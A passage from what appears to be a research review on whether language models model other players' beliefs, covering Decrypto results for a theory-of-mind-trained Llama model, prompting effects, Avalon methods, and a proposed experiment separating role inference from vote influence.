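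Lupu and colleagues tested one model trained this way, ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Sclar and colleagues trained further on theory-of-mind stories. As Eve, it guessed 4.0 codes correctly over the ten games, against 6.3 for the original, a difference well within the noise of three repetitions. As Bob, both versions lost every game through wrong guesses, the trained one slightly sooner, after 2.5 rounds on average instead of 3.0. The training didn't help and may have hurt a little. But the original already had the worst possible record as Bob, so a small improvement would hardly have shown, and one small model is too little evidence to judge the method.

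The prompting results are mixed too. Stressing Eve's ignorance had no effect in Decrypto, whereas the prediction step in Sohail and colleagues' experiment raised earnings. Such a gain may come from the extra writing rather than the prediction itself, so a convincing test needs a control like BEDA's random beliefs.

Ackerman's list of who knows what suggests a possible reason explicit prompts sometimes work. Reasoning models often write out the facts of a scenario before acting, which gives them much the same list. *Social World Models* (2025) uses written benchmarks to make a similar distinction between building a record of a social situation and reasoning from that record. If models mainly struggle to keep track of beliefs while choosing a move, a written record should help most in long games where knowledge keeps changing, and very little in rock-paper-scissors.

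According to *AVCORP* (2026), Wang and colleagues raised win rates in the hidden-role game Avalon with "recursive contemplation", and Light and colleagues raised them with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. The first method is closer to opponent modeling and the second to calculation. Since both helped, a higher win rate alone doesn't show which ability was limiting an agent. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), also on Avalon, gives part of the task to a separate probability calculation, which tracks who is likely to be on the evil side. The language model contributes an estimate based on what players say.

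Two designs from 2026 would allow a cleaner answer. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) varies the level of theory of mind assigned to vision-language models and tests each level under cooperation and competition, with 50 trials per combination for each model. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) has separate Werewolf and Avalon tasks for inferring hidden roles and for changing how the group votes. A researcher could train one copy of a model only to infer roles and another only to change votes, then give both a written test and a full set of games. If the written test measures opponent modeling, the first copy's score should rise and the second's should stay about the same. The games would show whether the first copy also played better.
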